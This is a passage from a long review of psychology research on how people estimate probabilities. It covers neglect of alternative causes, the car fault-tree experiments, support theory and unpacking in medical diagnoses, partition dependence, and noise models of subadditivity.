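A related objection applies to all the predictions. When people are asked how likely a depressed woman is to be lethargic, they may think the question is about lethargy caused by her depression. If so, they are right to leave out other causes. Fernbach and colleagues chose their wording to avoid this reading and thought it unlikely, but they admitted they couldn't rule it out.

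Fernbach and Rehder later provided better evidence. Their students learned about Myastars and other invented categories, took a test on what they had learned, and could see a diagram of the causes while they answered. In the third experiment, 48 students predicted a feature from one cause after being told that a second cause was present, that it was absent, or that its presence was unknown. Their ratings, on a scale from 0 to 20, averaged 17.8 when the second cause was present and 12.4 when it was absent. If they had thought the question was only about the first cause, the second should have made no difference. But when the second cause's presence was unknown, they answered almost as if it were absent, and its strength had no detectable effect.

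Most forecasts resemble the uncertain case, because a forecaster rarely knows whether a secondary pathway will be open. Even when the students knew that the second cause was present, they paid little attention to its strength. Raising its strength from 25% to 75% should have moved their predictions by 20 percentage points, but it moved them by about 5 percentage points (1 point on the 20-point scale).

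The first experiment is harder to interpret. In it, 96 students learned that unnamed features produced an effect in either 25% or 75% of cases without the named cause. Which figure they were given made no difference to their predictions when the named cause was present, even though they used the figures correctly when it was absent. But when the named cause had a strength of 40%, their average prediction was 13.4 out of 20. The ends of the scale were marked "sure that it doesn't" and "sure that it does", with no percentages, so we can only roughly treat this as 67%. Someone who forgot the other causes would answer 40%, and the correct answers were 55% and 85%. The students may therefore have made some general allowance for other causes without adjusting it to the figures.

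These experiments also show that diagnosis doesn't reliably protect people from the error. Students took the strength of the other causes into account when they had a single figure for all of them together. They ignored it when the other cause was a specific feature that might be absent, because they then had to multiply its strength by the chance that it was present. Fernbach and Rehder conclude that people want to be accurate but also want to save effort, so the errors depend on how much work the task requires. They found no sign that people save effort only when it is safe, since the students ignored the strength of the other causes even where this led to large errors.

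### Whether people look for other causes at all

People might leave out other causes because they never look for them, or because they find them but don't know how to use them. Brett Hayes, Guy Hawkins and Ben Newell tried to distinguish between these possibilities, first in a conference paper, *Why do people fail to consider alternative hypotheses in judgments under uncertainty?* (2015), and then in a longer article.

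In the first experiment, 900 people imagined being doctors deciding whether a patient with a red rash had a disease called Buragamo. They could ask for any of four pieces of information: how common the disease was, how common its absence was, how often people with the disease had the rash, and how often people without it did. Asking took one click and no arithmetic. Only 41% asked for anything about the alternative. When the instructions named another disease, Terragaxis, that could cause the same rash, 71% did.

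Participants in the second experiment learned that 80% of patients had Buragamo, and how common the rash was among people with and without the disease. When 10% of people with the disease and 90% of those without it had the rash, a patient's rash should have lowered the chance of Buragamo from 80% to 31%. Participants lowered their estimates substantially, but not enough. When the figures were reversed, they raised their estimates, again by too little. They also wrongly lowered their estimates when the rash was equally rare in both groups and so was not evidence either way.

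Hayes, Hawkins and Newell (2016), in *Consider the Alternative*, found similar results in four experiments, including two in which people only judged which information was relevant. They conclude that the neglect mostly happens at the start, when people decide what the problem involves, and that people use the alternative reasonably well once they have figures for it.

This view fits only partly with what Fernbach and Rehder found. Their students had the other causes on a diagram in front of them and still left the strength of those causes out of their predictions, so forgetting can't be the whole problem. The students may have thought the other causes were irrelevant, as Hayes and colleagues would expect, but that doesn't explain why they used the second cause when it was definitely present and ignored its strength when its presence was uncertain. Difficulty combining the figures probably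 contributed. People seem both to forget causes and to leave out the strength of causes they know about, and which mistake matters more depends on whether someone has already listed the causes and estimated their effects.

Hayes and colleagues found neglect in a diagnosis, which conflicts with Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman's finding that people do consider other causes when they diagnose. The choice of diseases may explain this. A clinician can easily think of other reasons for lethargy, but nobody knows what else could cause the rash of an invented disease. Hayes and colleagues told one group that the rash "could be caused by a number of diseases", without naming any. In that group, 42% asked about the alternative, almost exactly the same proportion as among people who had received no reminder.

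## The view that pathways not named are discounted

A residual category, the "all other causes" entry at the end of a list, only helps if people give it enough probability. The rash experiment by Hayes and colleagues suggests that mentioning other causes in general terms may not make them do so. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, had already measured how a cause's probability changes when it is moved from the list into the residual category.

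### A fault tree with missing branches

Their example was a car that won't start. Unlike an engineer's fault tree, their tree only sorted the reasons into groups. Six branches covered the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief, and a seventh was labeled "all other problems". Specific causes were listed under the branches, such as lights left on and cold weather under the battery. Participants imagined 100 trips delayed because the car wouldn't start, and estimated how many of the delays fell under each branch.

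Some participants saw a pruned tree, with three of the six named branches missing. A cause on a missing branch, such as a faulty ignition, could still stop a car from starting, so it now belonged under "all other problems". That category should have gained the whole share that people with the full tree gave to the missing branches. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the average answers of college students and of professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience. The table's last two columns show what people with pruned trees would have answered if they had ignored the missing branches completely, and if they had counted them in full.

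| Participants | Missing branches | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" on the pruned tree | If they ignored the missing branches | If they counted them in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 12.8% | 46.8% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, other engine problems | 7.8% | 22.7% | 16.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 9.7% | 44.1% |

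The column for ignoring the missing branches matters because shortening the list raises every remaining entry when the answers must still sum to 100. Slovic and colleagues point out that students who didn't see the starting, ignition and mischief branches only doubled the residual category, when they should have multiplied it by six. Even that doubling is mostly an effect of rescaling, since a student who had forgotten those branches would have gone from 7.8% to 12.8%, and the students' actual answer was only slightly higher. Most of the missing probability went to the causes they could see. They blamed the battery for 43% of the delays, compared with 26% on the full tree, and the fuel system for 31%, compared with 19%.

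Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to missing branches as laypeople, which seems too harsh. On the same pruned tree, the mechanics went about a third of the way from ignoring the missing branches to counting them in full, while the students went about 4% of the way. Only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 the pruned one, so some of this difference could be chance. Still, the mechanics who saw the pruned tree left out most of the probability that the others gave to the missing branches, even though experienced mechanics must know that ignition systems fail.

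Because the answers had to sum to 100, this experiment can't show whether people underestimate how often cars fail to start. In a second study, removing pathways from the tree lowered people's estimates of the overall chance of a starting failure, compared with the estimates of people who saw the full tree.

The instructions may have contributed to the result. The researchers called the branches on the tree "major deficiencies", so a student who knew little about cars could reasonably conclude that ignition faults must be rare, or the tree would include them. The researchers also warned that the named categories probably didn't cover everything, but they didn't indicate how much was missing. Mechanics have less reason to rely on a psychologist's diagram of a car, so their answers are better evidence that people discount causes they aren't shown. We can't learn the true share of each cause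 from either group's answers, because the researchers compared them with the answers of people who saw the full tree, not with records of breakdowns.

Decisions and Designs' *Advanced Decision Technology Program Annual Progress Report* (1977) also reports that adding detail to the tree's branches had relatively little effect, but splitting one branch into two made it seem more important. Whether a cause has its own line for an estimate seems to matter more than whether it appears somewhere in the diagram.

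The researchers were also interested in the fault trees that engineers use to estimate the risks of systems too new to have a long accident record, such as nuclear reactors. Slovic and colleagues list several pathways that experts had missed. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, a single fire damaged all five emergency core cooling systems because the cables that controlled them ran too close together. The DC-10 airliner failed in several early flights because its designers had not realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital controls. The researchers chose these cases because something had gone wrong, so the cases show that experts can miss important pathways, but not how often.

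### Why a list gets more probability than a general description

Tversky and Koehler proposed an explanation in *Support Theory*. In their account, someone who has to choose between two descriptions of events, A and B, judges how strong the evidence for each one seems. This strength is the description's support, written *s*, and the judged probability of A is its share of the total:

$$P(A, B) = \frac{s(A)}{s(A) + s(B)}$$

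The theory's main assumption is that people usually find less support for a general description than for a list of its parts. "A natural cause" and "heart disease, cancer or some other natural cause" mean the same thing, but people tend to find more support for the list.

Suppose someone judging the cause of a death finds 3 units of support for a natural cause and 2 for an unnatural one. The judged probability of a natural cause is 3/5, or 60%. If the question instead lists heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, and the person finds 2 units of support for each, the probability rises to 6/8, or 75%. The total is higher still if the person judges the three in separate questions, because each is then compared with a general description of all other causes. If "any cause except cancer" gets 5 units of support, though its parts would get 6 if listed separately, the judged probability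 of cancer is 2/7. Three answers like that sum to 86%.

Tversky and Koehler found this pattern when they asked people about causes of death in the United States. Participants gave heart disease a probability of 22%, cancer 18% and other natural causes 33%, for a total of 73%. Other participants judged the probability of death from any natural cause at 58%, which is 15 points lower even though it covers the same deaths.

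In this case the higher figure was closer to the truth. Slovic and colleagues reproduce somewhat older mortality statistics in which disease caused about 92% of all deaths from disease, accidents, homicide and suicide. But unpacking doesn't always improve an estimate. Someone who gives natural causes 58% leaves 42% for unnatural ones, which is already far too high. The theory predicts that the 42% would rise if that person read a list of accidents, murders and suicides.

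Tversky and Koehler report in *Support Theory* that the gap between the probability given to the whole and the total given to its parts is smaller when people estimate how often something happens in a group than when they judge a single case. They also found that the gap grows when people receive evidence that fits several of the possibilities. For example, learning that a patient is tired might make a doctor think depression, anaemia and poor sleep are each more likely, although they are competing explanations, which could make the sum of the separate estimates even less realistic.

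Rottenstreich and Tversky revised the theory in 1997. The original version assumed that the support for a list equals the sum of the support for its items. They found that the support for a list can be less than that sum, so listing items within one question may raise an estimate less than asking about each item separately. They suggested that people sometimes mentally regroup the items, or start from one item and add too little for the others. This fits the results from the car tree, where splitting a branch in two had more effect than adding detail inside it. Brenner and Koehler also developed a version of the theory in which each part contributes separately to the support for the whole. Support theory is not the only possible account. Some researchers trace the gap to random noise in people's judgements, and others have found that listing untypical examples can lower an estimate.

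### Doctors and diagnoses that nobody mentions

In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) asked whether doctors also discount possibilities that nobody has specified. In their first problem, 59 hospital doctors at Stanford read about a 22-year-old woman with pain in her lower right abdomen. Half gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had a longer list that added appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. All the doctors knew that the woman had only one condition and that their probabilities should sum to 100%.

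Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" a probability of 50%. Those with the long list gave 69% to the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" together, although these cover the same possibilities as "none of the above" on the short list. Doctors gave gastroenteritis 31% with the short list and 16% with the long one. A doctor who had only the short list might therefore have treated the woman for gastroenteritis with about twice as much confidence as a doctor who had the long one.

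The figures don't fit support theory perfectly. If the extra diagnoses only added support to the rest of the list, the probabilities of gastroenteritis and ectopic pregnancy should have fallen by about the same proportion. Gastroenteritis fell by nearly half, but ectopic pregnancy fell by only about a fifth, from about 19% to 15%. The difference may be chance, since these are averages from small groups, but the added diagnoses could also have competed more directly with gastroenteritis.

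In another problem, 52 expert physicians at Tel Aviv University read about a 67-year-old man who had just had a heart attack. Each judged the probability of one outcome.

| Outcome | Average probability |
|---|---|
| He dies during this hospital stay | 14% |
| He leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| He lives between one and ten years | 55% |
| He lives more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

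Exactly one of these outcomes must happen, so the probabilities should sum to 100%. The physicians who gave 69% to more than ten years left 31% for the other three outcomes, but their colleagues gave those outcomes a total of 95%. The average estimate for every outcome was also higher than its frequency in the medical literature. Each physician seems to have given too much weight to the outcome named in the question and too little to the others.

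Redelmeier and colleagues tested whether people simply overestimate whatever a question asks about. They gave the same case to 149 medical students in Toronto. Half judged the chance that the patient would survive his hospital stay, and the other half judged the chance that he would die. The averages were 78% and 21%, which sum to 99%. Because the total did not exceed 100% when the alternative was a single, obvious outcome, they concluded that people overestimate a possibility because the question specifies it, not merely because they are evaluating it.

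This result doesn't hold for every pair of alternatives. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues (2001) found some pairs of estimates that summed to more than 100% and others that summed to less. They infer that even when there are only two possibilities, people may think differently about the one in the question and the other one. Support theory therefore needs some adjustment, but these findings don't explain why the physicians' estimates for four outcomes reached 164%.

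A doctor might also assume that a possibility is fairly likely because a researcher asks about it. Redelmeier and colleagues accept that this could contribute to the effect, but reply that the Tel Aviv physicians knew others were judging different outcomes. They add that unpacking has had the same effect outside medicine, even when participants knew the researchers had picked the possibility at random. The assumption would also lead people to overestimate both survival and death, but the Toronto students did not do this.

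The effect can change recommendations as well as estimates. Another 148 medical students read about a woman with lupus who had a fever and a headache. When the description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, 20% recommended a CAT scan of her head. When it also mentioned four more serious conditions, including an infection inside the skull, 32% did. Both versions stated that many diagnoses were possible. A hint is harder to rule out here, because students may have taken the longer list as a sign that someone had examined the patient and was worried about those conditions.

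### Comparing the leading hypothesis with its strongest rival

People may still discount the alternatives even when all of them are named. If you hold 20 of the 80 tickets in a raffle, your chance of winning is 25% whether five other people hold 12 tickets each or one person holds 48 and four people hold 3 each. But the first case feels more promising because nobody else has as many tickets as you.

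Paul Windschitl and Gary Wells studied problems of this kind in 1998 and called the result the alternative-outcomes effect. Participants judged an outcome more likely when its alternatives were about equally likely than when one alternative was especially likely, even though the alternatives' combined probability was the same. Windschitl and Wells concluded that people tend to compare an outcome with its most likely alternative, when they should compare it with all the alternatives together.

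This could badly mislead a forecaster who has a leading hypothesis and many weaker ones. Suppose the leading hypothesis has a probability of 25% and ten alternatives have 7.5% each. The leading hypothesis is more than three times as likely as any one alternative, but there is a 75% chance that it is wrong. Even a forecaster who sees all ten alternatives on a list can be misled by considering them one at a time.

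### Alternatives that don't come to mind

Outside experiments, forecasters usually have to think of the alternatives themselves. In 2008, Rick Thomas, Michael Dougherty and colleagues described how this might work with a model called HyGene, short for hypothesis generation. In the model, a doctor's observations first bring similar past cases to mind. Those cases suggest possible diagnoses, and the strongest few enter working memory, which can hold only a small number of ideas. The doctor then judges each diagnosis against the others in working memory.

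The formula from support theory still applies, but the total includes only the alternatives the doctor has thought of. Suppose five diseases have support of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. A doctor who considers all five gives the leading diagnosis a probability of 5/15, or 33%. A doctor who thinks of only the two strongest gives the leading diagnosis 5/9, or 56%, for the same patient, because the other three diseases are missing from the total.

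If this account is right, people who can hold more alternatives in mind should make more consistent estimates. Dougherty and Hunter found in 2003 that subadditivity was weaker in people with greater working memory capacity. The mechanics' answers also fit the account, since experience repairing cars should make it easier to think of causes that the diagram leaves out.

People may also stop searching for causes too soon. In experiments described by Decisions and Designs, Shaklee and Fischhoff studied how people decide that they have explained an event well enough. Participants who already had a plausible explanation thought other possible causes were less likely to be involved. The order in which someone learns about causes could determine which ones seem important, since the first plausible one may end the search.

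The pathways that come to mind are also a biased selection. Slovic and colleagues describe a study of two American newspapers that ran more than three times as many articles about accidents as about disease, although disease killed about 16 times as many people. Members of the public made similar mistakes, estimating on average that homicide killed about twice as many people as emphysema, when emphysema killed slightly more. The study doesn't prove that newspapers caused these errors, since people's interests may also shape the news. The participants were given the name of each cause, which suggests that people can still underweight a dull pathway after it is named if few examples come to mind.

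Memory can't explain everything, however. Redelmeier and colleagues point out that the doctors with the short list of diagnoses could have forgotten appendicitis, but nobody forgets that a patient might live between one and ten years. They attribute the 164% to attention instead, because mentioning one range of years makes it more prominent than the rest. The evidence on recall is also mixed. Decisions and Designs describes two tasks in which Beyth-Marom and Fischhoff asked people to estimate the size of a category. How easily people could recall examples predicted their estimates better than the category's true size did in one task, but didn't predict them at all in the other.

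### How this differs from belief digitization

The students with the pruned tree gave the battery 43% and the fuel system 31%. If they had digitized, they would have treated the battery as the cause of every delay. Even a secondary pathway gained probability as long as it was listed. Belief digitization removes every pathway except the leading one, while the discounting in these experiments mainly affects unnamed pathways. Those pathways usually keep some weight through the residual category, but the students added so little to it that the missing branches barely counted.

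If people discount only the pathways they can't see, naming a secondary pathway should restore much of its weight. In the lake experiments, however, naming the less likely explanation was not enough. This may be because people with the car tree only had to divide probability among the causes, while people with the lake problem also had to use those probabilities to predict something else. The lake participants managed the first step but went wrong at the second. A forecaster could therefore make both errors, first giving too little probability to causes that nobody listed, and then forecasting from only the most likely of the listed causes.

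## The view that listed pathways are overestimated

Tversky and Koehler's participants put the probability of death from natural causes at 58% when they judged it as a whole, but their estimates for its three parts added up to 73%. The 58% may be too low because people overlooked some diseases, but it could also accurately reflect what they believe, with the estimate for each part about 5 points too high. If the estimates for the parts are too high, a forecaster who splits an outcome into pathways, judges each one and adds up the results will overestimate the outcome, and a longer list will make the error worse.

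This view requires an explanation of why people would overestimate the probability of each listed pathway. Researchers have suggested that detailed stories are easy to believe, that people start by giving every item on a list an equal share of the probability, and that random errors raise estimates of small probabilities.

### Scenarios that seem likelier once imagined

Philip Tetlock measured the accuracy of political experts' forecasts for about 20 years and described the results in his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). For part of the project, he borrowed an exercise from scenario consultants, who ask business clients to imagine several futures and write a full story of how each could come about. The exercise is meant to reduce overconfidence by making people less sure of any one future. Tetlock's experts tried it on the possible break-up of Canada and the future of the Japanese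 economy.

According to a summary on the economics website Econlib (2006), the experts' probabilities added up to about 100% before the exercise. Afterwards, they judged every outcome more likely, and the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%. Only one of the outcomes could happen, so that total was at least 58 percentage points too high.

LeCompte reports in a review of *Expert Political Judgment* that the effect was larger when a scenario contained more detail and when it described a change rather than a continuation of the status quo. It was also larger for specialists than for experts from other fields, and larger for the experts Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many ideas and question their own views, than for hedgehogs, who explain most events with one big theory. Foxes usually forecast better, but in this exercise the hedgehogs' habit of dismissing odd possibilities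 made them less prone to the effect. When Tetlock pointed out that the probabilities didn't add up, hedgehogs tended to return to their original forecasts, while foxes moved towards the ones they had formed during the exercise.

A scenario is a chain of events that must all happen, so adding an event can't make it more likely. The chance that Quebec secedes and Alberta then drifts towards the United States can't be higher than the chance that Quebec secedes. People often judge otherwise, an error known as the conjunction fallacy. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) described a woman called Linda, who studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. In some versions of the problem, more than 80% of participants thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman attributed this to representativeness,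 meaning that the added detail made the combined option sound more like Linda.

The same thing could happen to a forecaster who writes scenarios. If detail makes one route to Canada's break-up seem as likely as break-up in general, three such routes will together seem three times as likely.

It is less clear that the exercise made the experts' forecasts less accurate. Econlib concludes that it did, because the experts raised their probabilities for events that never happened, but LeCompte describes the evidence as limited. That caution seems right, because the exercises covered only two countries. When Canada stayed together, every scenario of its break-up failed at once, so dozens of missed forecasts amount to little more than one observation. Canada's survival also doesn't show that the risk of a break-up was small. Tetlock did not give up on scenarios, and *A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic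 and Tetlock, 2021) proposes combining them with probability forecasts.

### An equal share for every item

Someone who knows nothing about a set of K possibilities might reasonably give each a probability of 1/K, which psychologists call the ignorance prior. When people who do know something start from this prior and adjust too little, their answers depend on how someone happened to divide up the possibilities, because that division determines K. This effect is called partition dependence.

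*Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a replication of Fox and Rottenstreich (2003), gives the example of judging how likely Sunday is to be the hottest day of the week. Someone who thinks of two possibilities, that it will be or it won't, starts from 1/2, while someone who compares Sunday with each of the other six days starts from 1/7. In two studies described in *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*, participants could express doubt by giving a lower and an upper probability instead of a single figure, but their answers still depended on the number of possibilities.

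Craig Fox and Robert Clemen showed in 2005 that this drift towards equal shares occurs when analysts give experts a list and ask for probabilities. People who knew more about the subject drifted less, but even specialists in decision analysis drifted somewhat. They connected their results with the pruned car tree, where people gave too little probability to "all other problems". An equal split would give that category a quarter of the probability on a tree with four entries, but would give the same causes four sevenths on the full tree, where they take up four of the seven entries.

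A rough calculation shows how much of the car result this could explain. Let *w* be the weight people put on equal shares. An item that deserves a share P on a list of K items then receives

$$J = (1 - w)P + \frac{w}{K}$$

Every entry on the full tree must therefore receive at least *w*/7. The students gave "all other problems" only 7.8%, so *w* can't have been more than about 55%. Merging four entries into one should then lower their combined share by *w*(4/7 − 1/4), which is at most 17.5 points. But the students who didn't see the starting, ignition and mischief branches fell 32.8 points short. For the mechanics, the drift toward equal shares could explain at most 13.5 of 22.6 points. In both groups, this drift accounts for at most a little over half of the missing probability. The rest must have another explanation, probably that people neglected causes they couldn't see.

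Equal shares would still distort many lists of pathways. Suppose *w* is 30% and an unlikely pathway should get 2%. On a list of ten, it gets 4.4%. If someone who favors that pathway replaces it with five variants, making fourteen entries, the variants together get 12.1%, almost triple the original share, without any new information about the pathway.

### How random error makes the parts exceed the whole

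Random errors in judging probabilities don't always cancel out, so the average judgement can be wrong. *Surprisingly Rational* (Costello and Watts, 2012) shows why. In its model, people estimate how likely an event is by recalling past episodes and counting those in which it happened. For each episode, there is a small chance *d* that they misread it, counting an event that didn't happen or missing one that did.

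Suppose an event happened in 10 of 100 episodes and *d* is 10%. On average, the person correctly counts 9 of the 10, but also wrongly counts 9 of the other 90, and so arrives at 18%. For an event that happened in 90 episodes, the average estimate is 82%. The errors are equally likely in both directions, but a rare event gives people far more chances to count something that didn't happen than to miss something that did. In general,

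$$\text{expected judgement} = (1 - d)P + d(1 - P) = (1 - 2d)P + d$$

This pulls every judgement towards 50%. Now divide an event with probability P into *n* parts that can't occur together. Each part picks up its own *d*, so the judged parts sum to (1 − 2*d*)P + *nd*. The judgement of the whole contains only one *d*. Subtracting the second from the first gives

$$\text{sum of the parts} - \text{whole} = (n - 1)d$$

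With three natural causes of death, the sum of the parts exceeds the whole by 2*d*. A 15-point gap therefore requires *d* to be 7.5%, which means misreading about one memory in thirteen. If so, the belief behind the answers was about 59%. The 58% estimate for the whole almost matched that belief, and the sum of the parts was 14 points above it. This account explains the gap without assuming that people forgot diseases or were persuaded by a list.

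The same amount of noise is much more damaging when a forecaster divides an unlikely outcome into many pathways. The table shows an outcome with a true chance of 10%, split into equally likely pathways that can't occur together, again with *d* at 7.5%.

| Number of pathways | True chance of each | Average judgement of each | Sum of the judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 5% | 11.8% | 23.5% |
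| 5 | 2% | 9.2% | 46% |
| 10 | 1% | 8.4% | 83.5% |

The model also predicts no gap when an event and its opposite are the only possibilities. The two judgements should then sum to 100% on average, because noise raises the smaller one by as much as it lowers the larger. This fits the Toronto students' estimates of a patient's chances of surviving and of dying, which summed to 99%. Tversky and Koehler build this result into their formula, but in Costello and Watts's model it follows from the noise.

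A yes-or-no question has two possible answers, so an equal share is 50%. Setting K to 2 in the equation for equal shares gives (1 − *w*)P + *w*/2, which is the noise equation with *w* = 2*d*. When people judge pathways one at a time, the two explanations therefore predict the same gap, and data on subadditivity alone cannot distinguish them.

In *Cognitive Uncertainty*, Enke and Graeber (2023) measured the uncertainty behind the pull. In online experiments, they asked more than 3,000 people for a judgement and then how sure they were that it was close to the best answer. In one task, participants stated how certain they were that the correct probability was within 2 percentage points of their own. The less certain people were, the closer their probabilities were to 50%. Making the same problem more complicated increased both their uncertainty and the pull.

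If this also applies to lists of pathways, the gap between parts and whole should be largest for unfamiliar, complicated outcomes. But Enke and Graeber studied gambles, updating from evidence and economic forecasts, and did not compare wholes with parts. They also leave open whether noise causes the pull or people who know they may be wrong deliberately give more moderate answers.

### How strong the evidence for noise is

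Costello and Watts looked for combinations of judgements in which the noise should cancel. By the union rule, the chance that a day is cloudy plus the chance that it is cold equals the chance that it is both plus the chance that it is at least one. Each side of the equation contains two judgements, so noise should affect both sides equally. In their first experiment, 83 people judged 12 such pairs of weather conditions in Ireland. The two sides differed by an average of only 0.66 points on a 100-point scale, even though participants committed the conjunction fallacy in 49% of cases.

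In a second experiment, with 66 people in the analysis, Costello and Watts used combinations of judgements in which the effect of noise on one judgement was not cancelled by the others. One example is the chance of a cold, windy day plus the chance of a cold day without wind, minus the chance of a cold day. The true answer is zero, but noise should raise it to *d*. Four combinations like this averaged between 22.5 and 26.5 points. Two more, in which noise should leave 2*d*, averaged 48.7 and 52.7, about twice as much, as the model predicted.

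The evidence has some weaknesses, though. In the second experiment, two combinations that should have averaged zero didn't. The one based on the union rule averaged −3.9 points, and the other averaged +3.8. Costello and Watts reported an average of −0.01 across the two, but opposite errors don't support the model just because they cancel. Each combination's average is about three standard errors from zero if we treat all 594 values as independent, but the true margin of error is wider because each person supplied nine of them.

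A simple rule of thumb can produce the cancellation, although Costello and Watts also argue that none could. Suppose someone gives cloud 80% and frost 20%. For "cloudy and frosty" she averages the two figures, giving the lower one twice the weight, and gets 40%. For "cloudy or frosty" she gives the higher one twice the weight and gets 60%. These two estimates add up to 100%, as do her estimates for cloud and frost, so the union rule holds even though she thinks cloud and frost together are twice as likely as frost.

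Another difficulty is that the noise parameter *d* has to be about 25% to fit the weather answers but 7.5% to fit the causes-of-death answers. At 25%, the gap for natural deaths would have been 50 points instead of 15. People may well be noisier about some subjects than others, as Enke and Graeber's results suggest, but an explanation is hard to refute if *d* can be changed for every dataset. Researchers could measure the noise separately by asking the same person the same question several times.

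Noise probably explains some conjunction fallacies too. If two true probabilities are close, random error will often put them in the wrong order. But in this model it can't do so more than half the time, so it can't explain why over 80% of people made the error about Linda. Costello and Watts reply that the rate falls to between 10% and 50% when researchers use bets or remove other sources of confusion. Noise may therefore produce many of the ordinary errors, with a persuasive story adding to them in cases like Linda's.

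### When a list lowers the estimate

Naming a few pathways can make an outcome seem less likely, which should never happen if people always overestimate what they see on a list. *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* (Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues, 2004) compared a general description of an event with one that named some examples and ended with a catch-all category. Naming typical examples had no effect on people's estimates, but naming unusual ones lowered them. Participants thought death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" was less likely than death from "a disease".

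Sloman and colleagues suggest that people interpret both descriptions too narrowly. "A disease" makes them think of common killers such as cancer, while a list makes them think mainly about the diseases on it. The named examples therefore replace the ones people would have thought of on their own. Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai explain in *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment* that unusual examples should lower an estimate if they seem less likely than the examples they replace, and raise it if they seem more likely. Typical examples should have little effect on the estimate because people would have thought of them anyway.

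Varied examples also produce higher estimates of likelihood than similar ones. Hadjichristidis and colleagues found this across four experiments with 1,115 people and a range of topics. For example, they asked Italians how likely it was that a businessman would travel to a European city in the next month. Some participants read about "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague or some other European city", and others about "Warsaw, Marseilles, Helsinki or some other European city". One possible reason for the effect is that three cities in eastern Europe keep people's attention there, while Marseilles and Helsinki remind them of the rest of the continent.

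Extra detail can also lower an estimate by making a description harder to take in. In six studies reported in *Unpacking Unpacking*, Redden and Frederick (2011) found that unpacking an event often made it seem less likely, especially when the details would have come to mind easily anyway.

Neither support theory, which assumes that a list gets at least as much support as a general description, nor noise easily explains these results. "A disease" and a list ending in "any other disease" describe the same event, and each requires only one judgement, so noise should affect both equally. The results suggest that a forecaster who names three far-fetched ways for a bridge to collapse, followed by "or any other cause", could give a lower estimate than if she had simply asked whether it would collapse. This resembles the weak evidence effect, in which a small tax credit made people expect fewer electric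 cars. In both cases, a weak cause seems to displace stronger ones.

### Which was nearer the truth

Real frequencies can sometimes show whether the error is in the estimate for the whole or in those for the parts. For causes of death, the mortality statistics give about 92%. The estimates for the parts added up to 73%, which was closer than the 58% for the whole, though both were far too low.

Noise alone would produce the opposite. Under the model, the error in the whole is *d*(1 − 2P) and the error in the sum is *d*(*n* − 2P), so with three or more parts the sum can never be nearer the true figure than the whole is. If people had known the true figure of 92% and made random errors with *d* at 7.5%, they would have given about 86% for the whole and about 101% for the sum. Both of their actual answers were about 28 points lower than this. Noise can therefore explain the gap between the two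 answers, but not why both were so far below the true figure.

In Costello and Watts's model, P is the proportion of episodes in a person's memory, which may differ from the proportion in the world. People who read far more about accidents than about disease will underestimate natural causes even if they count their memories perfectly. Splitting "natural causes" into parts then improves the estimate only because it raises a number that was already too low. For unnatural causes, which people already overestimate, the same step would increase the error.

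The Tel Aviv physicians provide better evidence that people can overestimate listed possibilities, since their average estimate for each of the heart attack patient's four possible outcomes was higher than its real frequency. The patient was certain to have one of the four outcomes, so there was no underestimated total for a list to correct. For the same reason, this case can't show whether a list helps or hurts a forecaster judging a general outcome, such as death within ten years.

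Noise alone can't explain the physicians' answers either. With noise, the estimates for four outcomes that cover every possibility should sum to 100% plus 2*d*, so the physicians' total of 164% requires *d* to be 32%. Even an impossible outcome would then receive 32% on average. But the physicians gave death in hospital only 14%, so *d* can't have been above 14% if it was the same for every outcome, and the total should have been no more than 128%. At least 36 points must come from something else, such as the extra attention each physician paid to the one outcome in the question.

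In other cases, people's probabilities for a complete set of possibilities add up to less than 100%. Macchi, Osherson and Krantz report conditions in which this happens in *A note on superadditive probability judgment*. For example, some people judge how likely it is that alcohol freezes at a lower temperature than gasoline, and others judge how likely the reverse is. Most people know little that supports either answer, so both groups give low probabilities. Simple noise doesn't explain this, because it would make the two groups' probabilities sum to 100%.

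The available comparisons therefore don't show that estimating an outcome as a whole is generally more or less accurate than estimating its parts. A list that raises an estimate makes it more accurate if it was well below the truth and less accurate if it was already too high. For rare outcomes, the pull towards 50% makes estimates that are already too high more common, unless people have overlooked so many pathways that the estimate is still too low.

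### What noise can't explain about neglect

Overestimation of listed pathways is a good explanation for much of the evidence from sums, but it does little to explain belief digitization. In the stock market experiment, forecasts responded strongly to what the more likely policy implied and hardly at all to what the less likely one implied. Noise shrinks all differences by the same factor, 1 − 2*d*, so it can't remove the response to one policy while leaving a large response to the other. If *d* were 25%, for example, noise would halve the response to each policy and leave the ratio between them unchanged.

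If people's estimates drifted towards equal shares, the discrepancy would be worse. Someone whose estimates drifted towards 50% for each policy would pay too much attention to the less likely one, and her forecasts would respond to it too strongly.

The same argument applies when people predict an effect from one cause. When researchers ruled out other causes, students' predictions about goals and actions hardly changed, but their diagnoses rose sharply. If noise had hidden the other causes' effect on predictions, it should have hidden much of their effect on diagnoses too. Costello and Watts also limit their model to simple probabilities. They leave probabilities that depend on a known fact, such as these predictions and diagnoses, for future work.

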